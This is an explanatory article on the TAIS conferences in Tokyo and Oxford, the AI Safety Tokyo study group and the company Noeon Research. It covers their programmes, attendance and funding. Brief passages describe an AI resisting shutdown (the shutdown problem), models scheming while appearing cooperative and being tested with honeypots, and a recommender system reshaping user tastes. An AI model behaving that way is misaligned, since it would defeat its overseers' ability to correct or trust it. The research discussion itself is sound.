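# The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) in Tokyo and its organisers, AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research

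## What is TAIS, and where has it been held?

The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) is a small, free conference for people who research how to make AI systems behave as intended. It has taken place three times: over two days in Tokyo in April 2024, on one afternoon in Tokyo in April 2025, and over a full day in Oxford in May 2026. AI Safety Tokyo, a study group, organised both Tokyo editions with Noeon Research, an AI company with its office in the city. Noeon Research and the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative were partners for the Oxford edition.

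### The subject of the conference

Technical AI safety is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, by examining the systems or changing how engineers build, train and monitor them. AI governance, the study of the laws, policies and institutions around AI, is a separate field, though the Oxford event included both.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Even a highly skilled system has an alignment problem if it pursues the wrong goal. Technical AI safety also covers robustness problems, such as when a system with the right goal misreads a road sign because of a sticker. Since this definition of alignment doesn't specify which people, Ryan Kidd, a TAIS 2024 speaker, argued in the talk *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding* that research on aligning models with human values should be as open and democratic as possible.

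Much of the difficulty comes from how engineers make modern AI. They adjust a neural network's parameters, which are numerical settings that often number in the billions, until its outputs score well on training data, rather than writing rules for it to follow. Nobody can tell how the resulting network works just by reading the parameters. The organisers sorted the TAIS 2024 talks into six fields, several of which start from this problem.

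Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out which parts of a trained network carry which information, and how those parts combine to produce an answer. Some researchers trace small "circuits" of connected units. Others look for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then push the activity along that direction to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

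Developmental interpretability applies the same curiosity to training: researchers watch structure form inside a network as it learns, and look for phase transitions, abrupt changes at which a new ability may appear. The field draws on singular learning theory, the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different model. In a neural network a great many settings give exactly the same outputs, and Watanabe worked out how learning goes in such "singular" cases. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

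*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error, and *λ* (the learning coefficient) measures its complexity, and is smaller when more of the neighbouring settings do almost equally well. With few examples a simple solution can win in spite of its larger error. As *n* grows, the error term grows in proportion to it and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so at some point a more accurate and more complex solution takes over. That switch is a phase transition. Engineers do not train networks by Bayes' rule, however, and how far the theory carries over to real training is a matter for experiment.

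RIKEN AIP, an AI research centre in Tokyo, recorded a lecture by Watanabe on singular learning theory, deep learning and AI alignment on 20 March 2024, about two weeks before the first TAIS. Jesse Hoogland, who spoke at TAIS 2024, described the practical hope in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that if a theory can relate training data to the structures that form inside a model, engineers could choose the data that produces the behaviour they want. Hoogland compared AI today to the steam engine before engineers had the science to prevent disasters.

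A speaker at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* described the aim of scalable oversight as finding ways for human supervision to keep pace with more capable AI. A person cannot check every line of a very long program, so one proposal is a hierarchy in which weaker AI systems help check stronger ones, with a human at the top.

Agent foundations is more mathematical and philosophical. Researchers in this field study what an agent is and whether anyone could design one that is provably safe. A standard example is the shutdown problem. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The task is to design a useful system without that reason.

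Research on causal incentives uses diagrams to study similar worries. Researchers draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then work out which things a system would gain by influencing. For example, if engineers reward a recommender system for clicks, and its recommendations shape a user's tastes, which in turn shape clicks, then the system has an incentive to change those tastes. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the safety teams at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

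The sixth field, artificial life (ALIFE), is the least familiar of the six at safety conferences. Its researchers reproduce lifelike processes in software, for instance in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple local rules. The field is relevant to safety because something resembling a goal-seeking agent can emerge from parts that have no goals, and it would be useful to know when this happens.

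### TAIS 2024: two days of lectures in Odaiba

In *Announcing TAIS 2024*, AI Safety Tokyo announced a free one-day conference on 5 April for up to 150 people. The invitation covered eight fields, including argumentation and the use of thermodynamics to analyse computing systems, but neither of these became a heading on the final programme. By April the conference had grown to two days, 5 and 6 April, at the International Conference Hall of Plaza Heisei in Odaiba, an island district in Tokyo Bay.

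TAIS 2024 was an open, non-archival academic conference in the form of a lecture series. Because it was non-archival, presenting there did not count as formal publication, so researchers could show unfinished work and still send it to a journal afterwards. The organisers accepted full papers or extended abstracts until 31 January and promised replies by the end of February. In *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024*, they particularly encouraged artificial life researchers who would not otherwise have considered a safety conference.

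The organisers received 25 submissions and judged 19 of them relevant. They offered five of these a talk and the other 14 a place in the poster session, but only seven people presented posters, two of them in absentia. The programme had 18 talks, so most speakers must have been invited. Fazl Barez and Alex Spies shared the prize for best poster. Barez's poster was on how large language models relearn a concept after researchers remove it, and Spies's was on the structured representations inside networks that solve mazes.

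The speakers came from companies, universities and non-profit groups:

| Speaker | Organisation in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude |
| Noah Y. Siegel | Google DeepMind |
| Manuel Baltieri | Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit |
| Scott Emmons | Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley |
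| Ryan Kidd | MATS, a training programme for safety researchers |
| James Fox | London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations |
| Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden | Timaeus, a group that works on developmental interpretability |

Not every talk presented technical research. Kidd had a half-hour slot on the first morning to share lessons from two years of running MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. According to the abstract, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Ryan Kidd*, MATS had by then run five rounds, with 213 scholars and 47 mentors. The subject, how to find and train researchers, suited an audience that included many people new to the field.

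The organisers of TAIS 2024 counted 105 people in the room, including speakers. About 400 unique viewers opened the livestream, but no more than 18 watched at once. The peak is the better guide to how many people followed the lectures live from elsewhere, because the count of unique viewers includes anyone who watched for a minute and left. By that measure, the large majority of the live audience was in Odaiba. The organisers later put recordings on YouTube.

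### TAIS 2025: an afternoon of two workshops

The organisers dropped the lecture series for the second edition. They first planned the event for 19 April 2025, then moved it to Saturday 12 April, at Tokyo Midtown Tower, an office skyscraper in the central district of Akasaka. The TAIS 2025 event page lists a programme from noon to 5 p.m., with a short opening talk, a lunch break and two workshops of an hour and three quarters each. An evening social for 80 people followed. Entry was again free, and people of all backgrounds were welcome, whatever their research experience, according to AI Safety Tokyo's events page, *Interested in AI Safety?*.

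Ryota Kanai led the first workshop, representing Araya and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese organisation that promotes alignment research. The workshop covered global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience that says information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes at once. In the title, Kanai presented the theory as a key to AI consciousness and brain-to-brain interfaces, topics some way from mainstream technical safety. Adam Gleave's workshop, on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and how to secure it, was closer to the mainstream. Gleave is co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research organisation, and served on the programme committee of the Singapore Alignment Workshop, held eleven days later.

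When the organisers invited papers in October 2024, they kept most of the 2024 fields but no longer listed causal incentives separately. They added AI governance and a field that combined artificial consciousness with the ethics of how humans and machines should treat each other. Authors could submit up to eight pages, which the organisers' editors would assess without outside peer review. The organisers planned to present most accepted papers as posters and, in rare cases, to ask an author to run a workshop. The timetable has no separate poster session, so any posters must have been shown during the 45 minutes for lunch and networking, or at the start or end of the day.

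Attendance is harder to establish than for 2024. The room had 120 seats. The TAIS page showed "203 Going" while registration was full and a waiting list was open, and "169 Went" after the event. Neither number looks like a headcount, because both are well above the number of seats and the drop is what one would expect if people cancelled beforehand. The booking site probably relabelled its list of sign-ups once the date had passed. That makes 169 a measure of interest, and 120 the best available guide to how many people could sit in the workshops at one time.

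### TAIS 2026: a full day in Oxford

The third edition was the first held outside Japan. It took place on Thursday 14 May 2026 at the Examination Schools, a University of Oxford building on the High Street. According to the TAIS 2026 event page, in-person attendance was limited to 300 people, including staff, speakers and poster presenters, and online attendance was unlimited. The conference returned to the lecture format, with eight half-hour talks, two 45-minute panels, and posters during lunch and the coffee breaks.

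Barez, who had shared the poster prize in Odaiba and was now a researcher at Oxford, gave the opening talk on what it means to understand in the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind then spoke about the worry that a model might scheme, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Krakovna's approach, which also featured in a short talk at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, uses honeypots, staged situations in which a model has an opportunity to misbehave. More realistic honeypots can show more about how the model would behave outside a test. The organisers did not broadcast this session.

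Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), gave the next talk, "LLMs are not the way to alignment". He had outlined his argument five months earlier at a conference run by the news site Axios. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that LLMs lack a proper model of the world, and that telling them not to invent facts or do harm does not reliably stop them. If Marcus is right, much of the research at the earlier editions tried to fix the wrong kind of system. But showing that plain instructions fail does not show that every method fails, and researchers work on interpretability and scalable oversight because they do not expect instructions to be enough. Marcus could debate this with Krakovna, Barez and Andrei Krutikov of Noeon Research on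 the panel that followed, which Blaine William Rogers, the founder of AI Safety Tokyo, moderated.

The early afternoon talks were about engineering. Sara Bernardini of Oxford spoke on designing autonomous systems that take account of risk, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London spoke on robustness verification. Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input change within a stated range, such as a slight alteration to an image, will change the system's answer, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

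The rest of the day was mostly about governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ran a panel on recent developments in the United States, China and the European Union. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI spoke about regulating the most advanced AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge about whether the West and China could cooperate on safety. These sessions filled 105 of the 330 minutes of talks and panels, or about a third. The organisers had already asked for governance papers in 2025, but in Oxford the subject had its own block in the main programme. Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation gave the last talk, on how to model the risk of losing control of AI, which concerns both technical safety and governance.

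The figure of 300 is an upper limit, not a count of how many people came. A second listing for TAIS 2026 included a livestream link, so part of the audience may again have been remote. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter post *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, a reader mentions having met him "at TAIS in Oxford".

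## Who runs AI Safety Tokyo, and what does it do?

Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023 to get people in Japan interested in AI safety and, ideally, working on it. The group mainly runs a seminar, which met weekly at first and monthly by 2025. Nearly everything public about its size, results and finances comes from Rogers. He posted a funding proposal in early 2024 on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, and added an update there after TAIS 2025.

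### Founding

Rogers had a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years' experience as an engineer. At Five, a European start-up working on self-driving cars, he regularly hosted reading groups on machine learning. In AI Safety Tokyo's funding proposal he wrote that, as far as he knew "after some light research", he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety when he started. Others were doing at least related work, since the Tokyo company Araya co-organised a conference on alignment that March. Rogers was in Japan and spoke good Japanese, so he could approach people in person and invite them to lunch.

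He wanted to build a safety community in Tokyo from nothing. At best, he hoped the group would become the AI safety hub for Asia, finding talented people and sending them wherever they could do the most good. Visa problems, since resolved, kept him from seeking funding at the start, so he paid the costs himself, though he did not say how much they were.

AI Safety Tokyo says on its website that it was founded in January 2023, but on its Effective Altruism Forum page it says it has been meeting since 2022. The two dates may be only a few weeks apart, because Rogers wrote that the group was three months old in March 2023.

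### The benkyoukai

The group calls its seminar a *benkyoukai*, Japanese for a study meeting. Members pick a new paper or a recent policy change and discuss it at a level suited to technically minded people from outside the field. They come from computer science, mathematics, physics, law and philosophy. AI Safety Tokyo compares the meetings to seminars for an introductory safety course "that your university doesn't offer yet". The meetings are in English, and the group refers people who want discussions in Japanese to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN).

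Most members have jobs. The group's list of members and past guests includes engineers at Google and Amazon Web Services, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, and a technology lawyer, Harold Godsoe. Rogers sees its working membership as the group's main difference from other local safety groups, which mostly reach students and recent graduates. He thinks mid-career people bring more skills but also risk more by changing jobs.

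In the spring of 2025 Godsoe led a session on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Godsoe was to explain the scenario, and members were to discuss how likely it was. AI Safety Tokyo's announcement, also titled *AI 2027*, used a summary by Claude.

Another session discussed a poster from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, about AI systems that can change what their users want, as recommender systems can. The poster considers eight ways a system might respect a person's changing preferences and finds a fault in each. At a third meeting, members read an essay against mechanistic interpretability, one of the six fields at TAIS 2024. In its announcement, the group granted that the research is appealing, easy to teach and easy to publish, but asked whether it is useful. Other meetings covered Japan's AI Promotion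 Act and whether GPT is conscious, and Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN presented his research on why a very general AI would seek control over its future.

Rogers reported these attendance figures:

| | First year | From then until the update after TAIS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Weekly (47 meetings) | Monthly by the end of the period |
| Average attendance | 7 (range 4 to 13) | 7 |
| New people | 52 | 54 |
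| New people who came more than once | 31 | 16 |

The group is small, with a loyal core. Its 47 meetings drew an average of seven people, or about 330 attendances in total. Twenty-one people came only once, and the other 31 came an average of about ten times each. A smaller share of newcomers returned in the later period (30%, compared with 60% earlier), but there were also fewer meetings for them to return to. At the time of the update, Rogers counted 13 regulars, meaning people who had attended two of the last three seminars.

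In the update, Rogers gave the number of people who had ever come back as 52, but the correct total is 47 (31 plus 16). He may have taken the 52 from the first year's count of individuals.

The first year's guest lecturers included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The others were Colin Rowat of the Rakuten Institute of Technology and two independent safety researchers, Nicky Pochinkov and Stephen Fowler. Rogers also spoke to the general public at TEDxOtemachi, to undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology, and to lawyers at an event for Meritas Asia.

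AI Safety Tokyo held occasional afternoons of casual conversation for people who did not want a seminar, with coffee, snacks and a list of questions. It advertised them in Japanese and English. One question was whether AI is as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. With the AI Industry Foundation, which Rogers described as short-lived, the group also ran 14 seminars for business people and reached another 31 people. These seminars covered subjects such as copyright, data security and a notation for drawing diagrams of business processes, so some of this work had little to do with safety research.

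Rogers's boldest claim about the first year is that the group turned at least four mid-career academics and professionals into highly engaged effective altruists ("HEAs"). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Rogers also described these cases as career changes, which is generous for at least two of them. One person was working closely with ALIGN, and another had led discussions on an AI governance course and was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies. The third was still looking into a move to safety research, and the fourth was looking for a job on a safety team at a large AI company. Rogers did not name them, and the later update does not cover what became of them.

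### Selling the first year

In the 2024 proposal, Rogers tried to get paid for work he had already done. He applied to ACX Grants, a programme run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Applicants who did not get a grant could offer an impact certificate on Manifund instead. An impact certificate is a share in the credit for a charitable project. Investors buy these shares and receive part of the prize if a larger funder later decides the project did enough good to deserve one. Under the rules in *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, investors had to give any winnings to charity.

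Rogers valued the group's first year at a minimum of $60,000, kept 99% and offered the remaining 1%, worth $600. He based this figure on what organisers elsewhere earned. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid organisers of some university groups $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid $60,000 to $90,000 under a similar scheme. Rogers thought his group had done as well as the university groups he knew.

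Rogers could have argued for a higher price. According to Manifund (2024), the possible buyers had agreed to judge a finished project as if it were a grant application certain to succeed. By that logic, a funder willing to pay $60,000 for a one-in-five chance of some result should pay $300,000 for the result itself. Rogers estimated a one-in-five chance that the group would do as well as it did, but he admitted that he had made the number up, and he did not use it to raise the price.

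Austin Chen of Manifund bought enough to bring the project up to its minimum. He gave three reasons: he had met Luis Costigan, a member of the group, in Tokyo that January; he respected the dedication it takes to hold a study session every week; and TAIS 2024 was attracting attention. Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd, who both helped distribute money through Manifund, were going, and Alexander had mentioned the conference on his blog. Chen was paying for the first year, but the conference was in the second and had not yet taken place.

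Others thought the price too high. Saul Munn, whom Manifund hired around that time, put in $50 at the $60,000 valuation to signal interest, and said he would have been much keener at $20,000 or even $5,000. Alyssa Riceman called the work valuable but bought nothing, because she did not expect an investment at that price to pay off.

Figures from the rest of the market support them. Investors funded 12 projects to their minimum, putting in about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000. If AI Safety Tokyo was one of the 12, as Chen's purchase implies, it made up 30% of the combined valuation and received about 1% of the money. The other 11 had an average valuation of about $13,000.

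Munn was also wary that the same work would be paid for twice, though he had not decided whether this was bad. Most projects on the market were raising money for future work, which a funder would reward only once, after it was done. AI Safety Tokyo's first year was already over, so the investors were paying for past work, and a later buyer would pay for it again.

Rogers largely conceded the point. He said he had applied for an ordinary grant and "ticked the box because why not". He had kept 99% to make the double payment as small as possible, and had set the valuation so that the website would display the going rate for an organiser. He asked whether he should have sold the whole project at the lowest possible valuation instead. Keeping 99% did limit the first payment to $600, but it meant that almost everything he hoped to earn depended on a later funder. If a later funder had paid $60,000,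 Rogers would have received $59,400 of it.

A commenter called Jason asked how much of the group's success was due to Rogers. He pointed out that funders would pay for the same result several times if everyone who contributed to it sold a certificate for what would not have happened without them. Rogers first answered that every impact market has this problem, and that it was up to the funder to work out who deserved the credit. He then claimed all the group's listed successes as his work, including the existence of TAIS 2024. Costigan backed him up, while disclosing that they were friends. But TAIS 2024 illustrates Jason's concern, because Noeon Research co-organised it and both organisations could truthfully say that it would not have happened without them.

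In the discussion under *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, a commenter of the same name doubted that funders would know much more about some projects after a year than they did at the start. Manifund replied that a lot happens in a year, if only because some projects fail outright. That is less convincing for AI Safety Tokyo's first year, which was complete before it went on sale. The main thing left to learn was whether the four people really changed careers.

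Manifund expected the buyers to award prizes in 2025. That summer, in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), Alexander invited people from the 2024 market to request their final funding, and joked that he had forgotten about them until Chen reminded him. In the autumn, he announced the new grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) and wrote that he had not got to the certificates yet. There is no public record of anyone buying AI Safety Tokyo's certificates, and as far as public sources show, Rogers earned $600 for his first year of work. Manifund lost some of its enthusiasm for the idea, and in *What happened to impact markets* one of its founders concluded that small-scale trials were not worth the complication.

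### Money and leadership after the first year

In the update after TAIS 2025, Rogers wrote that Open Philanthropy had mentioned the group on its website as the kind of work it would like to fund, but had never funded it. He thought the group lacked people with time and energy for big projects more than it lacked money, though he added that with enough money to employ someone full time, it could run training camps and retreats or manage research projects. Many of the regulars wanted to work in safety but could not find suitable jobs in Japan.

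Rogers, the group's founder, moved back to the UK in late 2024, and the update mentions a "soft change in leadership" without naming a successor. He stayed involved. He wrote the update, and TAIS listed him and Kaitlan Melone, who both worked for Noeon Research, as the hosts of TAIS 2025. In late 2025, AI Safety Tokyo listed Rogers first and Melone second among its members, but gave neither a title within the group. Melone is the most likely person to have taken over in Tokyo, though no public source confirms it.

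In the update, Rogers promised monthly seminars "for the foreseeable future" and hoped to hold another TAIS the next year if partners and sponsors came forward. The seminars continued into the second half of 2025, with sessions on the AI Promotion Act and on ways to bypass language models' safeguards. The conference also went ahead, but in Oxford. There is no public information on who leads AI Safety Tokyo now or whether it has met in 2026. In January, its Effective Altruism Forum page listed no upcoming events.

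## What is Noeon Research, and how were the work and costs of TAIS shared?

Noeon Research is a private company of about 30 people. It co-organised both Tokyo editions of TAIS with AI Safety Tokyo, paid at least part of the cost of the first, and was a partner in the Oxford edition. AI Safety Tokyo's founder had paid the group's early costs himself, and few of its members had time for large projects. Some people belonged to both organisations, so it is hard to tell which organisation did which work.

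### The company

Noeon Research is a private company founded in 2020 with between 11 and 50 employees, according to Japan Dev's profile of it on that job site for software engineers. The company gives its team size as 30 in its own profile on TokyoDev, a similar site. Andrei Krutikov is the chief executive.

Noeon Research says its headquarters are in Tokyo, and its job adverts give an office in Minato, a central ward of the city. Japan Dev's description of the company also places its headquarters in Tokyo, but its listing gives London as the global headquarters and Tokyo as the Japanese one. The London entry may refer to a British company, Noeon Research UK Ltd. No public source explains how the British and Japanese businesses are related.

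### From a sentence to a solver

Noeon Research is developing a system called Noeon, which it describes as "natively agentic graph-neuro-symbolic". An agentic system carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the system combines neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. The graph connects the two. The company says the design draws on computational linguistics, knowledge representation (the study of how to write facts so a program can reason from them) and category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and how those connections combine.

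A staff rota can illustrate the process, though this example is invented and not the company's. Suppose a hotel has two receptionists, Aiko and Ben, and two shifts to fill, Monday night and Tuesday morning. The manager types three rules in ordinary language: one person works each shift, nobody works a morning straight after a night, and Aiko can't work on Tuesday.

The system first turns these sentences into a typed graph, a network of points and links that each have a type. Aiko and Ben are points of the type "person", and the two shifts are points of the type "shift". A link of the type "works" can run only from a person to a shift, so the system can reject one from Tuesday morning to Ben. The graph is also compositional, which means someone can join small graphs into a larger one whose meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. For example, the manager could add a second week without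 starting again.

From the graph the system produces an ontology, a formal statement of what kinds of thing exist in the problem, how they can relate to each other, and which rules they obey. It then translates the ontology into input for a solver, a program that looks for an answer satisfying every rule or proves that there isn't one. Let *a*₁ be 1 if Aiko works on Monday night and 0 if not, let *a*₂ be the same for Tuesday morning, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the corresponding numbers for Ben. The rules become:

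*a*₁ + *b*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ + *b*₂ = 1 (one person works each shift)

*a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ 1 and *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ 1 (nobody works a morning straight after a night)

*a*₂ = 0 (Aiko can't work on Tuesday)

Since Aiko is off on Tuesday, Ben has to take the morning shift. Ben therefore can't work on Monday night, and Aiko must.

But the Monday night shift ends at six on Tuesday morning. If the manager wanted Aiko to have the whole of Tuesday off, the rota is wrong, even though the solver made no mistake. The error occurred earlier, when the system linked the night shift only to Monday. A manager who can see the graph can find the missing link to Tuesday and add it. Then *a*₁ must also be 0, Ben would have to work both shifts, and the solver can prove that no rota satisfies all the rules.

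This is the sort of correction the company has in mind when it promises that every step will be "inspectable, auditable, and reversible". It doesn't define "reversible", which could mean that users can undo a step or that they can trace an answer back to the sentence it came from.

Solvers are old and dependable, but someone has to put the problem into formal terms first, and experts have usually done this by hand. Noeon Research calls that kind of translation brittle and wants to automate it, using a graph regular enough for LLMs to learn and manipulate. Other research groups also have LLMs write input for solvers, so the intermediate graph is the more distinctive part of Noeon's plan.

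The company's recent job adverts are consistent with this. Noeon Research's *Senior ML Engineer (LLMOps)* (2026) described a job fine-tuning, testing and deploying LLMs and helping to design components that combine machine learning with symbolic methods. A month later, Japan Dev's *Senior Backend Engineer, Automated Reasoning (Rust)* (2026) described a job working on a reasoning system that runs across many computers, and on "a system that truly understands programming languages". Software may therefore be one of the first things the company wants Noeon to reason about. LLMs are evidently a substantial part of the work, since the company offered ¥18 million to ¥21 million a year for the LLM post and ¥14 million to ¥17 million for the reasoning post, although the LLM post required less experience.

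### What the approach would do for safety

Noeon Research says it focuses on interpretability "in order to unlock capabilities safely". Interpretability researchers usually try to work out what goes on inside an ordinary neural network, either during or after training. Noeon Research instead wants to build a system that reasons in a readable form from the start. If this works, an overseer could see which fact or rule led to a bad decision and change it, without having to retrain a network and not know whether that would fix the problem.

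How much safety this would bring depends on how much of the reasoning takes place in the graph. An LLM that translates a request into a graph is still a neural network, and nobody can read why it produced one translation rather than another. In the rota example, the manager can check the result because there are only two people and two shifts. A graph for a large program might have millions of links, and the company would then face the same problem as researchers in scalable oversight, because a person could inspect any step but not every step. A readable system may also have the wrong goals. Readability helps people notice a bad goal, but they still have to look for it and know what to do about it.

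Noeon Research's slogan is "Interpretable general intelligence", so it is trying to advance AI capabilities as well as make AI safe. Some people in AI safety would welcome a more transparent route to general AI. Others think any new route is dangerous while alignment remains unsolved. The company says only that it takes alignment seriously and doesn't "turn [its] noses up at AI safety research".

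Noeon Research does not appear to have published a paper, a test result or a demonstration of the system. Its public claims come from recruitment profiles, which companies write to attract applicants. The profiles describe what Noeon Research intends to build, but they are not evidence that the system can handle a problem much harder than the rota, or that it does so more safely than an LLM with a solver attached.

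### Who did the work and who paid in 2024

The original announcement, which Rogers posted under the name Blaine, named AI Safety Tokyo as the conference's host and Noeon Research only as a sponsor. Authors sent their submissions to Rogers at an AI Safety Tokyo address. In AI Safety Tokyo's funding proposal from early 2024, Rogers wrote that the group was organising the conference with Noeon Research, and after the event the two took joint credit as organisers. The company may have taken on more work as the conference grew from one day to two, or the announcement may have left out some of its work.

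Noeon Research is on record as covering only one cost, travel and accommodation for authors whose presentations were accepted. Only five people came to Tokyo to present a poster, so even if all five accepted talks were given in person, the offer would have covered about ten submissions. Invited speakers probably cost more, since they gave most of the talks and many of the speakers worked in the United States or Britain. One respondent to the organisers' survey hoped to have travel and accommodation "taken care of again" as a speaker, so somebody paid for at least some speakers, most likely Noeon Research, though the organisers did not say who.

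AI Safety Tokyo's *TAIS 2024* credits a second sponsor, Reaktor Japan, the Japanese branch of a Finnish software consultancy, and thanks EA Japan, the country's effective altruism group, for translation. The organisers provided their website, press releases and official messages in Japanese, though it isn't clear how much of the translation EA Japan did. They considered simultaneous interpretation of the talks but decided it cost too much.

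After the conference, the organisers thanked three collaborators: Reaktor Japan, the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) and the AI Industry Foundation, with which AI Safety Tokyo also ran seminars for business people. They didn't explain what ALIGN or the foundation contributed. They had earlier called Reaktor Japan a "sponsor", which suggests that they used the terms loosely.

Several of these groups had personal links to AI Safety Tokyo, whose list of members and guests includes Esa Koskinen, an engineer at Reaktor Japan, and Luis Costigan, who founded Effective Altruism Japan. The study group was small and had little money, but its members had employers and friends who could help.

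### Sponsors in 2025 and 2026

*Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) also lists AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research as the hosts of the previous conference. A team of editors was to choose the papers for 2025, but the organisers didn't say which of them the editors worked for.

The organisers began looking for money soon after the first conference. A sponsor of TAIS 2025 would have its logo on the website, printed materials and merchandise, and could give a short presentation at the start of the day. It might also have a booth if the venue had room. Potential sponsors were asked to write to AI Safety Tokyo, so the study group seems to have handled the fundraising, or at least the correspondence.

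No public source names the companies that accepted, if any did. The TAIS 2025 timetable lists "Sponsors" in the opening half-hour, alongside a welcome and a short talk, but the organisers did not name any. Noeon Research may have paid again, since it was still a co-organiser and the event included lunch for up to 120 people, but this is a guess. After the event, AI Safety Tokyo directed possible sponsors of a 2026 edition to a preliminary list of sponsorship levels on the 2025 website.

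The credits for the Oxford edition were quite different. They listed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research as partners and MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, as the sponsor. Ryan Kidd of MATS had spoken at the first conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, gave "information support", which probably means they publicised the event. OAISI, an AI safety group in Oxford, helped find volunteers or supplied them.

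AI Safety Tokyo is missing from these credits. Rogers moderated a panel, but the organisers listed him as a member of Noeon Research. The study group may have helped in ways the credits don't show. Noeon Research is the only organisation credited for all three editions.

| | TAIS 2024 | TAIS 2025 | TAIS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers or partners | AI Safety Tokyo, Noeon Research | AI Safety Tokyo, Noeon Research | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Noeon Research |
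| Sponsors | Noeon Research, Reaktor Japan | Not public | MATS |
| Other help | ALIGN, AI Industry Foundation, EA Japan | Not public | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Foresight Institute, OAISI |

There is no public budget for any of the three editions. Admission was always free, so the money must have come from the organisers, partners and sponsors. Noeon Research is the most likely to have been the largest funder in 2024, because it was the first sponsor and covered authors' travel. The amount it paid and its share of the total are unknown.

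### Staff in common

AI Safety Tokyo lists three people who work at Noeon Research: Rogers, its research communications officer; Kaitlan Melone, its "Operations and Talent Acquisition Liaison"; and Krutikov, its chief executive. The list does not distinguish members from "honoured guests", so Krutikov may have come to the study group only as a guest. Rogers and Melone were more involved, and were the two named hosts of TAIS 2025.

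It isn't clear when Rogers joined Noeon Research. His 2024 funding proposal describes his career without mentioning a job there, and lists the company only as a collaborator on the conference. That doesn't rule out his working there at the time, because the proposal sought money for the study group's first year and referred readers to LinkedIn for the rest of his qualifications. He may have organised TAIS 2024 as a volunteer working with a sponsor, or as the sponsor's employee.

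By the second edition at least, it is hard to separate the two organisations' work. When Melone or Rogers booked a room or answered an email, they could have been acting for the study group, the company or both. AI Safety Tokyo doesn't make the distinction in its own list of events, which includes both Tokyo editions among those that "we or our sister organisations" organised.

AI Safety Tokyo, a study group that depended on people's spare time, could hardly have run a two-day international conference alone. Noeon Research, a little-known company, would have had more trouble attracting safety researchers without a safety group as a partner. But the two organisers' accounts of TAIS aren't independent of each other, because Rogers, who wrote the public update on AI Safety Tokyo's work, also worked at Noeon Research.

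### What the company stood to gain

The organisers were open about wanting TAIS 2024 to give both of them a good international reputation. This is useful to Noeon Research because it recruits from abroad for a project it describes as a challenge to mainstream research. A conference with speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also brings the company into contact with people it might otherwise never meet. Melone's job included recruitment.

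Noeon Research UK Ltd also held the attendees' personal data for TAIS 2026 in Oxford. As data controller, it was legally responsible for deciding how and why to use that data. The registration notice allowed it to share names, affiliations and email addresses with sponsors unless people opted out, and a second listing by the Technical AI Safety Conference gave a Noeon Research email address for opting out. The only purpose the notice gave for the company's own use of the data was running the event.

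Noeon Research was most visible on stage at the Oxford panel "AI Safety in the age of AI reasoning", where it supplied two of the five participants, Krutikov as a panellist and Rogers as moderator. The panel followed a talk by Gary Marcus against relying on LLMs for alignment. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic methods alongside neural networks, which is also the idea behind Noeon. A sceptic could see this as 75 minutes of favourable publicity for one of the event's partners.

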